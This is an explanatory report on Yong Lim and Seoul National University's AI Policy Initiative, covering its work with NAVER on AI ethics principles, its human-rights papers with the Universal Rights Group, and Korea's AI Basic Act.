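# Yong Lim and the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative

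## How the initiative began and what Yong Lim does in it

The Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI) is a research group that works on the law and governance of artificial intelligence. It is part of the university's Center for Law and Economics and has been active since 2017. Yong Lim, an associate professor at the law school who specialises in competition and technology law, co-founded and directs it. Haksoo Ko, a professor at the same school, was its co-director in 2021 and perhaps for much longer. The group holds an international conference, publishes papers on regulation and on human rights, and has helped companies, including the Korean internet company NAVER, write ethics rules for their AI.

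Two Seoul National University sources give 2017 as SAPI's starting year. The university's faculty profile, *Yong Lim*, lists Lim as director of SAPI from 2017 to the present and places the group at the Center for Law and Economics. *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025* (2025), a notice from the Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI), a separate research centre on the same campus, also dates SAPI's work from 2017. Neither source gives a month or mentions a founding document.

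### Korea in 2016 and 2017

Korean interest in AI jumped in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at go by four games to one. Go is popular in Korea, Lee had dominated the professional game for over a decade, and most people had thought the game was still too complex for a machine to beat a player of his class. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, rank the match among the most important triggers of Korean debate on governing AI. They remember the public reaction as shock followed by fascination, with only some fear. Lim is SAPI's director, so this is partly an insider's view of the climate in which it began.

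*지능정보시대의 전망과 정책대응 방향 모색* (Seong and Hwang, 2017), a review of research on the coming "intelligent information age", notes the same surge of interest after the match. Seong and Hwang had expected to find a body of empirical studies but found too few for a broad survey of research trends, so anyone starting a policy group that year had few such studies to draw on.

The government had begun making AI policy by then. In December 2016 a group of ministries led by the science ministry published a master plan for an "intelligent information society", a term that covered AI and the data and networks it runs on. The plan listed a proper ethical and legal framework among its main tasks. But according to Park and colleagues, policy up to 2018 focused on developing the technology, and officials worried more about early regulation stifling innovation than about AI doing harm. A presidential committee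 began work on the plan in 2017. That year the National Assembly received four bills, on the intelligent information society, the "fourth industrial revolution", robotics and new industries, but none became law.

Legal scholars and outside groups took up the ethical side at about the same time. In a Yonsei University law journal, Lee (2017) compared the December 2016 plan with what leading countries abroad were doing about the social and ethical risks of the same technologies. In June 2017 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, held a workshop in Seoul with two partner organisations. The Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2017) describes the workshop and raises questions about autonomy, accountability and a widening knowledge gap between a small circle of AI experts and the many people their systems affect. Lim was finishing a Harvard doctorate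 that year, but that is not evidence that the workshop had anything to do with SAPI.

South Korea eventually enacted a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* calls it the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the European Union's. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act's stated aims are to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. The Act singles out "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, loan assessment and hiring. It also creates an AI safety research institute, encourages companies to form ethics committees, offers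 incentives to foreign AI experts and requires foreign AI companies operating in the country to name a Korean representative.

### Purpose, staff and money

The sources consulted do not include the founders' reasons for starting SAPI. The nearest thing to a statement of purpose is in the conference notice from the Center for Trustworthy AI, which describes SAPI as bringing together Korean and foreign experts from academia and practice to explore where AI policy and governance should go. By that description, SAPI brings experts together at least as much as it does research.

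NAVER's account of the early years fits this. The company began working with SAPI in 2018. In the Korean edition of the *NAVER-SAPI AI Report*, dated 29 November 2021, NAVER recalls attending SAPI's annual conference and its seminars, including one on AI and the future of society. These events covered economic growth, labour, ethics, and the direction of policy and technology abroad. For this passage, NAVER cites SAPI's activity report for 2017 to 2020, published in 2021.

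In a foreword to the same volume, SAPI's directors wrote that a flawless answer to the problems of AI is not available at the start, and that societies have come to terms with earlier disruptive technologies through trial and error. They also wrote that building trustworthy governance is everyone's task as well as industry's. This position is moderate and unsurprising in a volume written with a company. The foreword dates from four years after SAPI began, so it is weak evidence of what anyone had in mind in 2017.

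The size of SAPI's staff remains unknown, and Ko and Lim are the only people identified in these sources as holding posts there. The imprint of the NAVER report lists SAPI and NAVER's policy research department, Agenda Research, as authors but names no individual researchers from either.

The sources consulted also contain no information about who funds SAPI. This gap matters more than the others because SAPI advises companies on rules that they then apply to themselves, and a reader would want to know whether those companies also fund it. In the report, NAVER observes that it could put time and money into working with outside experts on its ethics principles, and that a start-up would find this hard. NAVER therefore spent resources on the collaboration, but it is unclear whether any of the money went to SAPI, or whether the university or the government supports the group.

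### Lim's career and fields

Lim came to AI policy from competition law. He took his first law degree at Seoul National University and a master's at Harvard in 2010. He remained enrolled at Harvard for the S.J.D., its research doctorate in law, which he finished in 2017, the year SAPI began. According to Competition Policy International's author biography, *Yong Lim*, which gives no dates, he practised at the Seoul firm Kim & Chang before he became an academic. He joined Seoul National University's law school as an assistant professor in 2015 and became an associate professor in 2019.

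His dissertation, which Competition Policy International lists as *The Rules of the Game in a New World*, is about antitrust and digital personal data. Antitrust law regulates firms' market power and developed around prices and output. Many digital services charge users nothing and collect their data instead, so competition lawyers ask whether a large store of personal data can itself give a firm market power, and whether weak privacy protection can count as harm to competition. These questions overlap with AI policy because much of AI relies on the same data.

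The Seoul National University profile lists his fields as competition law, information technology law, consumer protection law, and AI and data governance. It also lists him as the Korea Competition Law Association's director of international affairs from 2015 to 2019 and then its executive director until 2021, so he was helping to run the association during SAPI's first four years. The OECD's profile, *Yong Lim*, lists him as a member of its expert group on AI, data and privacy and describes his writings on digital platforms, data privacy, who owns data, and whether users can move it between services.

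The best evidence on whether these interests shaped SAPI's is Lim's OECD profile, which says that as co-founder and director he has contributed to government policy on digital competition and helped industry set "responsible guardrails and processes" for AI and XR (virtual and augmented reality technologies). Such profiles usually come from their subjects, so this is probably his own summary. It shows that he counts competition policy as part of his work at SAPI, but not that the group took up data and platforms because of him. Ko works on much the same subjects, which could also explain the group's focus.

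### Haksoo Ko and the question of titles

Ko is a law professor who studied economics at Seoul National University, took both a law degree and a Ph.D. in economics at Columbia, and practised law in New York and Seoul before teaching. His subjects are law and economics, data privacy and AI law. The Korean news magazine SisaIN introduced him on a 2021 speaker page as co-director of SAPI, associate director of the university's AI institute, and president of both the Asian Law and Economics Association and the Korean Association for AI and Law. SAPI is older than the Korean Association for AI and Law, which was founded in May 2018 according to Jang's *인공지능의 법적 쟁점에 관한 전문가 의견조사*, a survey of experts on AI's legal problems. Ko's field also matches the name of the centre that houses SAPI, which may be why the group is there, though this is only a guess.

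Lim's title varies by source. The university lists him as "The Director" since 2017, the OECD as "co-founder and director", and Competition Policy International as "Co-Director". The last two biographies are undated, but both call him an associate professor, a rank he has held only since 2019. "Co-Director" was therefore in use at some point after SAPI's second year, not only at its founding.

The best evidence is the NAVER report, because it has two dated editions with essentially the same foreword. Ko and Lim signed the foreword as co-directors in the Korean edition of November 2021. In the English edition, which NAVER (2022) posted on 28 November 2022, the only signature is "Yong Lim, Director".

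Ko's appointment as a regulator is a likely reason for the change. In *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*, a welcome note for CTAI, Ko writes that the centre started work in 2022 and that he left its research soon afterwards to chair the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator. He served a three-year term and returned to the university in October 2025, so the term began in about October 2022, a few weeks before the English edition appeared with Lim's name alone. It would have been hard for him to keep signing forewords to company reports while serving as a regulator. However, he writes only about leaving his research at CTAI and does not mention SAPI, so the end of his co-directorship is an inference from dates.

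The titles conflict less than they first seem to. Lim has probably been a director throughout, which is consistent with the university's single entry for 2017 to the present. He shared the post with Ko in 2021 and appears to have held it alone from late 2022. No source shows Ko in the post before 2021, although the two men may well have started together. "Co-founder" implies that Lim had at least one partner, and Ko is the natural candidate, but no source calls Ko a co-founder. It is also unclear whether Ko has returned to SAPI. He signs his message to CTAI as a professor of law and as that centre's initial principal investigator, and does not say whether he has gone back. The OECD's profile *Haksoo Ko* calls him co-director, but it is undated and almost word for word the same as the 2021 speaker page, so it does not establish that he holds the post now.

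The director's week-to-week work is harder to establish than who has held the title, because none of the biographies describes the duties. The forewords show Lim speaking publicly for SAPI, first with Ko and then alone. The OECD credits him with advising government and industry "as the co-founder and director", wording that does not distinguish his personal advice from the group's.

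## Ethics principles and reports written with companies

SAPI's best-documented work with a company is the NAVER AI Ethics Principles, five rules on developing and using AI that NAVER published on 17 February 2021. NAVER runs Korea's most popular search engine and says nearly every team in the company uses AI. The principles are a form of self-regulation, since NAVER wrote them for itself and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Most of the following account of their drafting comes from NAVER and SAPI, which both took part in it.

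### How NAVER and SAPI wrote the principles

NAVER had been consulting SAPI and attending its events since 2018. It says these discussions persuaded it to explain its view of AI to the public. It wanted to stick to problems that come up in development, because science fiction shapes so much of what people think about AI. It also wanted rules that would satisfy the public without interrupting innovation.

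In early February 2020, SAPI gave NAVER reference material for its internal discussions. SAPI advised the company to work out which values mattered most to it, build its ethics principles on those, and collect opinions from people inside and outside the company. NAVER's policy research department, Agenda Research, then worked with SAPI on a report about the company's technologies, services and philosophy. That report became the basis for the principles.

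Starting from the company's values probably affected what the principles cover. NAVER's chief executive already described the business as a "daily tool", a phrase that runs through the principles. The Consumers Union of Korea started from the consumer's side. Its Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI, released in November 2020 and summarised by Park and colleagues, includes accountability and relief for damage, neither of which has a separate principle in NAVER's list.

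That same month NAVER's technical leaders reviewed a draft that included the clause "Designing a reliable and safe service". The drafters had added "reliable" only to strengthen "safe", but reviewers worried that readers could take the Korean word to mean "trustworthy", a much broader idea often treated as one of the final goals of AI ethics. After long discussions with SAPI, NAVER changed the clause to "Accounting for safety in service design", which is clearer but promises less. SAPI took part in the detailed drafting, but NAVER does not record which side proposed the new wording, so it is unclear whether SAPI pushed NAVER towards stricter or looser terms.

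NAVER and SAPI made what NAVER calls the final revisions in late 2020. They held an online meeting to collect staff feedback only afterwards, on 3 February 2021. Executives had nominated the participants a month earlier. NAVER reports no change to the text as a result. In its account of the drafting, NAVER mentions outside experts but no consultation with users or civic groups, although SAPI had advised it to seek outside opinions.

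The public webinar followed on 17 February. Ko gave the welcoming speech, and Lim was among the speakers. Public interest was high because of Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The start-up ScatterLab had launched it in December 2020, and it gained hundreds of thousands of users within a month. A scandal followed over its discriminatory remarks and its disclosure of personal data. The scandal cannot have prompted the principles, because NAVER's leaders had reviewed the draft before the chatbot came out.

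### What the principles commit NAVER to

The official English text, from NAVER (2021), has a preamble under which everyone at the company will respect five principles:

1. Developing human-centered AI. NAVER will put human-centred values first. It accepts that AI is fallible and will keep improving it.
2. Respecting diversity. NAVER will try to develop and use AI that does not unjustly discriminate against anyone, whether or not they use its services.
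3. Balancing reasonable explainability with convenience. NAVER will give users reasonable explanations of its AI, on request or when necessary. How much it explains, and how, can vary with the context.
4. Accounting for safety in service design. NAVER will design services that do not harm people at any stage, including after launch.
5. Protecting privacy and data security. NAVER will try to protect privacy beyond what the law requires and will design for data security throughout.

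It would be hard to hold NAVER to much of this. On discrimination and privacy, NAVER promises only to "endeavor", and the commitment on explanation lets it judge what is reasonable. The safety commitment is firmer, but the text beneath it covers threats to life and physical harm, not financial loss or distress. The principles also include no complaints procedure, outside reviewer or consequence for a breach.

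### The two joint reports

The *NAVER-SAPI AI Report*, published in November 2021 and in English a year later, is mostly a guide to NAVER's technology, from translation to robots. One chapter near the end covers the drafting history. Lim concedes in the foreword that this account may be overdone, but defends the detail as transparent communication.

NAVER also planned to open an internal channel where staff could raise ethical questions and get help from SAPI, to run a programme sharing its experience with start-ups, and to publish two more joint reports, one of case studies and one on general progress. According to NAVER, the *2022 Case Study* came out in Korean on 30 December 2022 and in English on 30 August 2023. It is unclear whether the start-up programme ran or the progress report appeared.

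The *2022 Case Study* covers a search service that lets children ask 3D dinosaurs questions, and two versions of CLOVA CareCall, an automated telephone service. The first version, started in March 2020, phoned people who needed COVID-19 symptom checks. NAVER then adapted CareCall for middle-aged and older people, especially those living alone. This version was tested in a district of Busan from November 2021 and launched in May 2022. It typically calls once or twice a week and chats about meals, sleep and outings. If someone misses two calls in a row or gives a worrying answer, the system flags this for a local official to check. By October 2022, 38 local governments were using it.

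One concern was that elderly users might forget they were talking to a machine. According to NAVER, a local official explains the service when a person signs up, but NAVER accepted that users also needed help to recognise this during the calls. A reminder in every call would have been the simplest remedy. NAVER decided against it because constant reminders could spoil the comfort people took from the conversation. It settled on three measures:

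- The conversation guide defines CareCall's role as a "call-based AI chatbot".
- The system avoids remarks that imply it has a body.
- If a user asks its age or gender, it answers that it is an AI and has neither.

This applies the third principle and seems to largely favor convenience. A user who never asks could presumably finish a call without a reminder.

NAVER handled privacy in a similar way. CareCall has a memory function, so it can ask about a hospital visit the user mentioned in the previous call. To avoid seeming intrusive, NAVER limits what the system retains to general information. This still covers a fair amount. In NAVER's sample conversations, the system follows one person's back pain, doctor's visit and medicine over three calls. NAVER asks for separate consent to process health information.

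NAVER also reports a worry, attributed only to "some", that calls from a machine would deepen loneliness. It answered that CareCall expresses empathy and that users like it. In a survey of elderly users in the Busan district, 94.9% wanted to continue and 89.9% felt comforted. NAVER does not give the number of respondents, and users' feeling comforted by a call does not show that they were less isolated months later. Even the prizewinning academic study of CareCall that Kim (2024) introduces is not fully independent, since three of its four authors worked at NAVER, one of them as an intern.

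The *2022 Case Study*, which SAPI co-wrote, does not credit SAPI with any of these design choices. It also reports no case of a service falling short of a principle. The study is useful for seeing how NAVER reasons about a trade-off, but much less useful for finding out whether NAVER ever had to give anything up to follow the principles.

### CHEC, the internal consultation process

In November 2022, NAVER introduced a standing process for applying the principles, according to *AI for people*, a NAVER case study on the European Commission's Futurium website. In this process, called Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), NAVER's AI policy staff discuss a service with the people who plan and build it, from the first plans until after launch. They consider how the service might affect society, suggest improvements, and use the cases to make the principles more concrete.

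NAVER says its policy team works with outside experts such as SAPI so that the advice it gives through CHEC fits real plans and development work. Park Woo Chul, the NAVER lawyer who presented CHEC in Geneva in December 2024, argued in a press release (NAVER, 2024) that ethics principles can become "mere platitudes" when the people who write them do not understand conditions on the ground. NAVER stresses that CHEC is a consultation, not a one-sided inspection.

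Developers may be more open with a colleague who wants to help than with an inspector. But a consultation can also end with everyone agreeing to launch, and in these accounts NAVER doesn't say how many services were reviewed or give an example of one that CHEC delayed or stopped.

On 7 July 2026, NAVER (2026) published its AI Safety Framework 2.0, which replaces CHEC with CHEC 2.0 and covers safety as well as ethics. An AI Safety Center, set up in March 2026, guides the teams that run services, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. NAVER will assess a service before launch if it falls in an area that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact and could seriously affect people. The framework also covers economic harm, which the 2021 safety principle left out. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that NAVER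 had already applied CHEC 2.0 to its new AI Tab, from design to launch.

The framework still names SAPI as a partner in AI policy. It lists advice from "independent external experts" on safety evaluations as a separate activity. SAPI members could be among those experts, but NAVER does not present SAPI as its evaluator.

### XR Hub Korea

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also worked with Seoul National University, but SAPI's part in this is much harder to establish. In September 2021, Facebook named the university as a recipient of its $50 million fund for research on the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds (Buaeri, *Facebook to Invest $50 Million in Metaverse Research*). The fund was for institutions worldwide, and the university's share is unknown. In June 2022, Meta and the university launched XR Hub Korea to study policy on extended reality (XR). *Meta, Seoul National University jointly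 set up XR research center* (Lee, 2022) lists plans for workshops on biometric data that autumn and a policy hackathon and conference in the second half of 2023, but does not mention SAPI or Lim.

The university's AI institute, AIIS, was the only part of the university that visibly worked on the hub, and it ran an innovation contest with Meta. Ko, its associate director in 2021, was a personal link between AIIS and SAPI. Meta lists Lim as a member of its XR Academic Network, and according to his OECD profile, he helped industry set guardrails for XR. None of this shows that he or SAPI ran the hub.

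The contest's winners included a team from the university and a Singaporean company, according to AIIS's *XR 허브 코리아*. In September 2022 a Meta representative was still promising to work with Korea through the hub, The Asia Business Daily's *Meeting with Rep. Kim Young-sik Following Vice Chairman Ahn Hyung-hwan of KCC* reports. What happened after that is unclear, including whether the 2023 events took place.

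### The argument over self-regulation

Lim bases his case for company principles on the faith in trial and error he expressed in his foreword. ETNews quotes him at the webinar as expecting that once leading companies have worked out principles this way, "many startups will follow their examples". He also said that working out how to put the principles into practice matters more than announcing them. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, went further at the same event, calling industry's own principles, rather than tighter government rules, the fundamental solution to AI controversies.

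The idea is plausible, since a start-up with ten employees is unlikely to spend a year drafting principles with a law school. But ScatterLab, the best-known Korean start-up in this area, is not a clear example. Park and colleagues, including Lim, report that the privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021 for using people's data without proper consent, and that ScatterLab announced new ethics principles in early 2022. It may well have looked at NAVER's principles, but it had also recently been fined under a binding law.

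One objection to principles like NAVER's is that they bind no one. Park and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose 2021 article "The End of an Era" concerns the move from self-regulation to hard law, for doubts about leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. They also note that 120 Korean civic groups called in May 2021 for AI laws to guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. Both criticisms apply to SAPI's work, though neither was a response to it specifically.

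The same dispute came up again in August 2026, when the government announced non-binding national AI ethics principles. The document sets out three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said "there are no sanctions for not following them". An unnamed industry official thought they would change little, because companies "obviously need to do" these things anyway. The government plans to add case-based guidance and self-assessment checklists for each sector.

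Choi's criticism applies only partly to SAPI. He wants industries and companies to write concrete codes for individual services, and NAVER and SAPI had begun doing this with the CareCall case and CHEC. But his point about sanctions applies equally to NAVER's principles. That objection is weaker now than in 2021, because the AI Basic Act is in force and company principles no longer have to substitute for a general AI law.

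The objection about independence seems to me harder to answer. SAPI advised NAVER on the principles, helped draft them, presented them with NAVER and then co-wrote the study of how well NAVER's services followed them. A group in that position has a stake in the principles looking successful, even if everyone in it is honest and no money changes hands. Lim's 2024 academic article with Park and Cho, supported by a government research grant, lists NAVER's principles among notable examples from industry. It names SAPI as NAVER's partner and reports no potential conflict of interest. The passage describes the principles without evaluating them, so the harm is small, but it is not an outsider's account.

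SAPI has good reason to work with companies, because advisers who refuse to do so have little chance of changing a product before launch, and an outsider would probably never have learned about the argument over "reliable". Someone else would still have to judge the results, preferably with access to the services that went through CHEC and the freedom to publish what they found.

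## Papers on AI regulation, competition and human rights

SAPI also writes for governments and diplomats. Since 2022, SAPI and the Universal Rights Group (URG), a think tank in Geneva, have published a set of papers each year on human rights and new technologies. Lim has managed at least part of that series. He writes separately, under his own name, about Korean AI regulation and about competition.

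### Four sets of papers with the Universal Rights Group

The idea behind the series, a human rights-based approach to technology, was already part of Korean diplomacy. It means governing a technology by starting from the rights people hold under international law. In 2021 South Korea led a resolution on new technologies in the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's main forum of states on human rights. The resolution stressed the importance of this approach, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts 'New Technologies and Human Rights' Resolution*. SAPI and URG published their first papers on the approach a year later, with support from Korea's mission to the UN in Geneva. It is unclear whether the support included money. The mission's support probably got the papers a better hearing among diplomats than a university group could get alone, but it may also make it awkward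 to criticise Korean policy in the series.

The four sets are:

- **2022:** *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to New and Emerging Technologies: A Framework*, which sets out the general model.
- **2023:** papers for technology start-ups and on global norms, which apply the model to AI and consider the Human Rights Council's part in developing guidance for states and companies.
- **2024:** a set subtitled *From Concept to Implementation*, on putting the approach into practice.
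- **2025:** four papers, launched under the title *Operationalizing the Framework*.

The last date is inferred from two other sources, because URG's page for the fourth set, by Sonnenberg, Moosa and Limon, is undated. The United Nations' *Policy Report Launch Event* (2025) lists a launch at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 5 December 2025. Wesleyan University's *The Allbritton Center presents at the United Nations in Geneva, Switzerland* (2025) describes a talk by Stephan Sonnenberg in Geneva on the same day and puts the series in its fourth year.

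Sonnenberg wrote the first and last of the four 2025 papers, Aly Moosa of the Gates Foundation the second, and Marc Limon of URG the third. Lim was project manager for all four and for the policy meetings and consultations that went with them. URG's page lists no authors for the earlier sets of papers, and Lim may have written parts of those.

SAPI seems to get some of its research from people with jobs elsewhere. URG describes Sonnenberg as a SAPI professor and Moosa as a SAPI affiliate, but Sonnenberg also directs a human rights programme at Wesleyan, an American university, and Moosa works for a foundation.

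SAPI and URG planned to present preliminary findings from the 2023 papers at a 90-minute, invitation-only meeting on 17 November 2023, according to Universal Rights Group's *Policy Dialogue on a Human Rights-Based Approach to Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The audience would come from governments, universities, civil society and the UN. The papers were due to be published the next month.

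### Why start from human rights law

When SAPI advised NAVER on its ethics principles, it told the company to identify the values that mattered most to it. A human rights-based approach starts instead from obligations that the company did not choose. Its main attraction is that a company cannot remove an inconvenient right from a treaty the way it can leave an inconvenient value out of its own principles.

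CircleID's *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like* (2023) makes a general version of the argument, not specific to SAPI. States already recognise human rights law, and new ethical principles are unlikely to gain the same standing. Ethics can therefore be a useful complement to that law, but using it as a substitute does harm because it can weaken the law that already applies. CircleID cites UNESCO's recommendation on AI as one example of an approach based purely on ethics, and Park and colleagues report that Korea helped to draft it. Korea has therefore promoted both human rights and ethics approaches abroad, and SAPI has likewise worked on both in Korea.

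Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states have a duty to protect people from abuses involving businesses. *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology* (2021), a paper from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), applies this duty to abuses involving technology companies. Under the same principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the state meets its duty. To meet this responsibility, a firm should find out whom its business could harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and tell people what it did.

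Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The state should outlaw discrimination in hiring and give rejected applicants a way to complain. The company should test whether the software marks down women or disabled people, fix it if so, and keep checking once employers are using it. These duties centre on the applicant, who didn't buy the software and may not know it exists.

One weakness of the approach, which CircleID concedes, is that it is often hard to tell what a right requires of a particular product, because human rights treaties use broad language and AI systems are complex and opaque. For example, an engineer cannot tell from a right to equal treatment which of several statistical measures of fairness to use. The words "implementation" and "operationalizing" in the titles of the last two sets suggest that SAPI and URG saw the same problem.

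### The Geneva event of December 2024

SAPI, URG and the Korean mission hosted the event for the third set at the UN's Geneva office on 5 December 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* reports that NAVER's lawyer Park Woo-cheol presented CHEC, the company's internal consultation process on AI ethics. NAVER also described a 2023 guide to using its chatbot CLOVA X and the first version of its AI Safety Framework, introduced in 2024. The article follows NAVER's 6 December announcement of its part in the event, and does not describe the audience or say whether anyone questioned the presentation.

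At an event about putting human rights into practice, the company example came from NAVER, SAPI's own partner, and concerned a voluntary process. NAVER was an obvious choice because few Korean companies had as much practical experience to report. It would have been more informative to hear from the users' side as well, such as from an official who uses CareCall or a group representing its elderly users.

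### "A Tough Balancing Act" and the promote-first pattern

Lim's main scholarly work on Korean regulation is the 2024 article *A Tough Balancing Act*, written with Do Hyun Park and Eunjung Cho, who state with him that all three contributed equally. It is not a SAPI publication, and Lim gives the law school as his address. The article argues that Korea has followed a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach to AI, in which the government builds up the industry and postpones binding rules.

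Their best evidence is the government's own ethical standards, which all ministries issued jointly on 23 December 2020. The three principles and ten requirements were fairly conventional. Governments also commonly say that ethics and growth are compatible, but Korea took the unusual step of making growth part of the standards' purpose, with the stated aim of creating a "self-regulatory environment" that would avoid constraints on research and industrial growth.

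The pattern predates the current interest in AI. In 2007 the government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter, one of the first in the world, partly to help the robot industry, but never adopted it. Park and colleagues suggest that the public had little reason to care, because most Korean robots were in factories where few people encountered them. In its 2019 national AI strategy, the government called for standards on trustworthy AI but did not specify any.

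International work did little to change this. Korea chaired the group of more than fifty experts that drafted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI a year later. These bodies mostly produced voluntary recommendations, so Korea could take a leading part without regulating at home. According to the paper, Korea also used the meetings to voice doubts about placing strict duties on companies too early.

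Self-regulation in Korea was also less independent of the state than the term implies. According to the article, officials used incentives, guidance and direct talks to push companies towards policy goals, and company principles came to resemble the government's. The principles SAPI wrote with NAVER were voluntary, but the government was openly encouraging such documents at the time.

The paper attributes public excitement about AI to AlphaGo's victory, and public worry to the Lee Luda chatbot scandal. ScatterLab, the chatbot's developer, could have used people's messages without consent if it had pseudonymised them for scientific research. The privacy regulator decided that ScatterLab had not pseudonymised them well enough, and that a chatbot repeating whole sentences from real conversations was not research. The decision set a legal precedent because it was the first time Korean authorities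 had treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law.

The claim about opinion is plausible, though the evidence cited for it is press coverage and policy documents, not polls. The effect on legislation was mixed. Two bills introduced in 2021, after the scandal, took opposite approaches. Nearly three-quarters of the July bill, the Act on Artificial Intelligence, was about developing and using the technology, and it asked developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy. The November bill, the Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, put specific duties on developers and gave rights to users of high-risk systems.

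Later bills tried to do both at once, and this incongruity is the paper's main concern. A 2022 bill kept the category of high-risk AI but required little more than notification. Its basic principle was "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", which meant that companies could release a system first and the state would deal with any harm afterwards. One of the 2023 bills included the same principle alongside outright bans and criminal penalties, and it is hard to see how a court could have applied both. A consolidated bill stalled after industry objected to the high-risk rules and civic groups objected to the permissive principle.

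### Testing the diagnosis against the AI Basic Act

The journal accepted the article in April 2024 and published it in July, so it does not cover the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December. The authors expected the Assembly to weigh the costs and benefits of any proposal carefully and not simply adopt another jurisdiction's framework.

That forecast was at best half right. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) finds that Korea modelled the Act on the European Union's AI Act but made it less strict. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and a different person from Lim's co-author. In his account, the science ministry wanted a law quickly and wanted authority over AI, which also interested every other ministry. It put promotion and regulation into one bill so that each side would get something. When the bill reached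 the judiciary committee, the chairman said it should pass first and that amendments could fix any unfinished parts.

The article was more accurate in its diagnosis than in its forecast. The Assembly dropped the permissive principle after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission fought it, but the Act is still permissive in other ways. It has more provisions on promoting AI than on regulating it. Unlike the European law, it bans no uses of AI outright, and the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry also announced a one-year grace period from January 2026, during which it investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

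The people who shaped and studied the Act are a fairly small group. The ministry gave the drafting to the National Information Society Agency, which also supported Microsoft's *New Digital Order* (2024), a position paper on AI governance in Korea. Microsoft thanks Lim in it, under his SAPI title, but doesn't say what he contributed, so the paper doesn't count as his work or SAPI's. Lim and his co-authors thank Sangchul Park in their article, and one government grant helped fund both that article and Park's. Park is well informed, but he is arguing for changes he helped design. He sits on the presidential AI council, which has called for amendments based partly on a draft from a committee he chaired.

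#### Too burdensome

Sangchul Park mainly criticizes the Act for putting duties on the wrong companies. The Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Unlike the European law, it does not distinguish companies that build AI systems from those that use them. The ministry worried about burdening every industry, so its guidelines treat a business that merely uses AI as a "user", which leaves most of the duties with developers and resellers.

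In the hiring software example, one company develops the software, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to choose among applicants. European law gives the developer and the employer duties for the applicant's benefit. Under the Korean ministry's reading, the developer and the start-up must protect the employer, who has no duties, and the rules mostly don't cover the applicant. The guidelines recommend also considering people like the applicant, but Park finds no basis in the statute for some of their recommendations.

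Park argues that developers cannot do much of what the guidelines require. They are supposed to monitor systems after release and gather feedback, yet they often have no contact with the people affected. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may not know who is using it. The guidelines also require a small reseller to protect a large employer that could protect itself by contract.

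He is also unhappy with the rules for the most powerful models, which apply above 10^26 operations of training computation. He says no Korean model had reached that threshold by early 2026. He wants the government to reconsider it because models now gain much of their ability from computation done when they are used, which the threshold does not count.

#### Too weak

Civic groups such as the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy think the Act does too little. They wanted rules closer to Europe's, including bans on certain practices. Park reports that they issued a statement the day after the Act took effect, accusing it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission took a similar position. In September 2025 it opposed postponing the Act, and in December it asked for stronger protection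 of human dignity in the detailed rules.

Park portrays these groups as politically powerful, and they did help defeat the permissive principle. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*, an interview about Korean civil society, describes them as less sure of themselves. Organisations did not know how to respond to the speed of AI development, and formed a coalition called AI Civil Action to push for more accountability. Both accounts could be true, since a group can block one clause without having much influence over the rest of a law.

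In August 2023 the Commission recommended a human rights impact assessment, a check before release of whose rights a system could damage. Article 35 of the Act includes one, but companies need only "endeavor" to carry it out and face no penalty if they don't. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which is a real incentive for firms that sell to the government. For the hiring software, though, the Act exempts the employer, who knows how the software will be used, and leaves the assessment to the developer or reseller, who would have to guess.

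Even this may not apply to most hiring software, because the ministry's guidelines count hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated. A system that ranks applicants for a manager to review would probably not qualify. The ministry has said that few systems qualify today apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over.

This makes the criticism that the law is too weak more convincing, at least for now, than the criticism that it is too burdensome. A confusing duty does little damage to a company if it covers almost no products and carries a small fine. Park's point about who gets protected is much stronger, and it is close to the civic groups' position. He wants lighter regulation than they do, but they agree that the law should protect the job applicant. The kind of human rights-based approach that SAPI and URG promote would also do this.

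### AI, data and competition

Lim, whose original field was competition, gave a presentation on AI, data and competition to the OECD's Competition Committee on 12 June 2024. He discussed market concentration as one of the risks of AI, and the idea that competition policy could borrow risk-based methods from AI regulation. The presentation was his own work, not a SAPI paper.

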